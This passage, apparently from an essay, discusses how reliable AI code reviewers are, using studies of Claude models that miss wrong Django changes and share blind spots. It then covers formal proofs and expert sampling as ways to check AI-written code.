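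CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they sometimes lacked knowledge they needed, such as how a particular Python library worked.

CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Reviewers who edited its comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and included fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. This works best if the reviewer can tell real bugs from nonexistent ones, which is harder for someone who doesn't know the library.

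Models have improved greatly since then, but they still miss many plausible errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three Claude models to review 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a Python framework for building websites. Every change was meant to resolve a reported problem and had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers used stricter tests and comparisons with the official fixes to classify 55 of the changes as wrong and 35 as correct.

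The reviewers could read the problem report and the project's code and run tests they wrote themselves, but they had no internet access. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

| Model | Effort | Wrong changes it accepted | Correct changes it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% |
| | Medium | 47% | 6% |
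| | High | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% |
| | Medium | 60% | 9% |
| | High | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% |
| | Medium | 64% | 20% |
| | High | 51% | 11% |

Opus at high effort therefore had a hit rate of 55% and a *d′* of about 1.7, roughly midway between the invented novice (0.80) and expert (2.49) in the earlier example. With more effort, it caught more wrong changes without rejecting more correct ones, so it had become better at telling them apart rather than just more suspicious. If 16.7% of incoming changes were wrong, about the rate for Django changes that pass the standard tests, 8.8% of those it accepted would still be wrong.

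The true hit rates may be higher. An AI model examined the 55 wrong changes and judged that the problem report clearly required the behavior checked by the stricter test for only 6 of them, and did not require it for 32. Opus at high effort accepted only one of those 6 changes, but 17 of the 32. Some of its apparent misses may have been reasonable decisions, though 6 changes are too few to give a reliable hit rate.

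The reviewers' comments were sometimes more useful than their verdicts. Across all models and settings, they accepted wrong changes 290 times, but in 111 of those reviews they described the fault. A person would have to read the comment to learn of the fault, and would then have to decide whether it mattered, which can require knowing what the code is for.

Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI to review code before a project accepts it, but the results give little support for relying on such a reviewer alone.

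### Errors that AI models share

A second AI reviewer helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong changes, and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have rejected about 14 of the same changes (29 × 27 ÷ 55), and about 42 between them. They actually rejected 22 of the same changes, and so only 34 between them.

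This overlap would also mislead anyone who used it to estimate how many errors remained. Comparing the two reviewers' findings gives an estimated total of about 36 wrong changes (29 × 27 ÷ 22), so a team that had caught 34 would think it had found nearly all of them, when 21 remained.

The two models come from the same company and probably share much of their training data, but that may not be the only reason for the overlap. Some errors are hard for any reviewer to notice, and both models may have treated some of the stricter tests as unreasonable.

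Having memorized the official solution didn't seem to help Opus either. Shen and colleagues asked it to write the official fixes from the problem reports alone, and for 38 of 67 problems it reproduced every line that it couldn't have copied from the report. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong changes for those 38 problems, and 31% for problems where it had reproduced only some of those lines. It may have approved changes that resembled the memorized fix, or the 38 problems may have been harder.

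Asking the same model again is unlikely to help much. When Opus reviewed 20 of the changes a second time at high effort, it never changed its verdict. A model from another company may have learned different things, as Gemini had about reserve fuel. But none of Zietsman's four tools caught the error in the medical codes in any of 20 reviews, so even agreement among four AI reviewers can be falsely reassuring. An AI reviewer gives useful feedback if it has learned a rule that the user doesn't know, but its confidence is a poor guide to whether it has.

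### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program, while a test covers only the inputs someone tries. In formal verification, someone writes a precise statement of what the program must do, and a person or an AI then writes a proof that the program does it. A small program called a proof checker examines every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the AI will have to try again. A novice can therefore rely on the proof without understanding it or trusting the AI.

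Formal verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see if any make it fail.

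EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 fuzz tests. They show that for every input under 64 MB, the tested program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Here the proofs provided feedback that neither ordinary testing nor human reviewers had provided.

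The guarantee assumes that the researchers' mathematical descriptions of the processor and Linux are accurate, and it covers only the property that someone chose to prove. Claude could prove that the refund function never crashes, and the function would still calculate the wrong refund in a leap year because it divides by 365. To prove that the refund is correct, someone would have to state the contract's rule precisely, and a programmer who doesn't know the contract might state the wrong rule.

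Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that this takes skill, but the refund example supports their claim. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommends that people name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Keles notes that even well-known verified systems had bugs, and that a person can check a bug report more easily than the definitions behind a proof.

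Proofs can greatly reduce the amount that people have to check. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to trust only the about 26,000 lines it rests on, which describe the required properties and the processor. Only an expert in cryptography can judge whether those lines describe what secure messaging requires.

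### Testing a tool on a subject you know

Someone worried about Gell-Mann amnesia could test an AI tool on a subject they know, write down how often it is wrong, and assume the same error rate elsewhere. A written record makes the errors harder to forget. But it can't show whether a particular piece of unfamiliar code is right, so it mainly helps people decide how suspicious to be.

The error rate may also be very different in the new field. In Zietsman's third experiment, Claude caught the error in ship numbers every time but never caught the one in medical codes. The experiment tested code review, but a model that doesn't know a rule is also unlikely to follow it when writing code. A shipping expert who tested Claude on ship numbers could therefore expect far too much of it on hospital software. A tool may also do worse when its user can't give it good instructions, and it may do better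 on a small new project than in a company's large private system.

A short test is also imprecise. If a programmer finds 4 errors in 20 outputs, the tool's true error rate on such tasks could plausibly be from 8% to 42%, even if the programmer noticed every error. The result is therefore more useful as a reason to have code in the unfamiliar field checked than as a prediction of how many errors the check will find.

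### Asking an expert to check a sample

An expert in the unfamiliar field can provide the missing feedback directly. Few researchers who described checking AI-written scientific code had asked anyone else to look at it. An expert's time is expensive, but checking a sample of the code takes much less time than checking all of it.

A small sample can rule out only high error rates. If an expert checks *n* randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is about 10% for 30 outputs and about 1% for 300. If the expert misses one error in five, the limit for 30 outputs rises to about 12%.

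The sample also has to include cases where the code goes wrong, such as leap years for the refund function. For a single function like this, asking the expert to choose unusual cases is better than checking ordinary ones at random.

Asking the expert for the expected answers before showing them any code or output may also help. The marketing professionals missed basic points about marketing while reading an AI's technical explanations, and an insurance specialist could be distracted in the same way. The programmer can begin by asking what might change the amount of a refund. The specialist might then mention the cancellation penalty, which the programmer would not have known to ask about.
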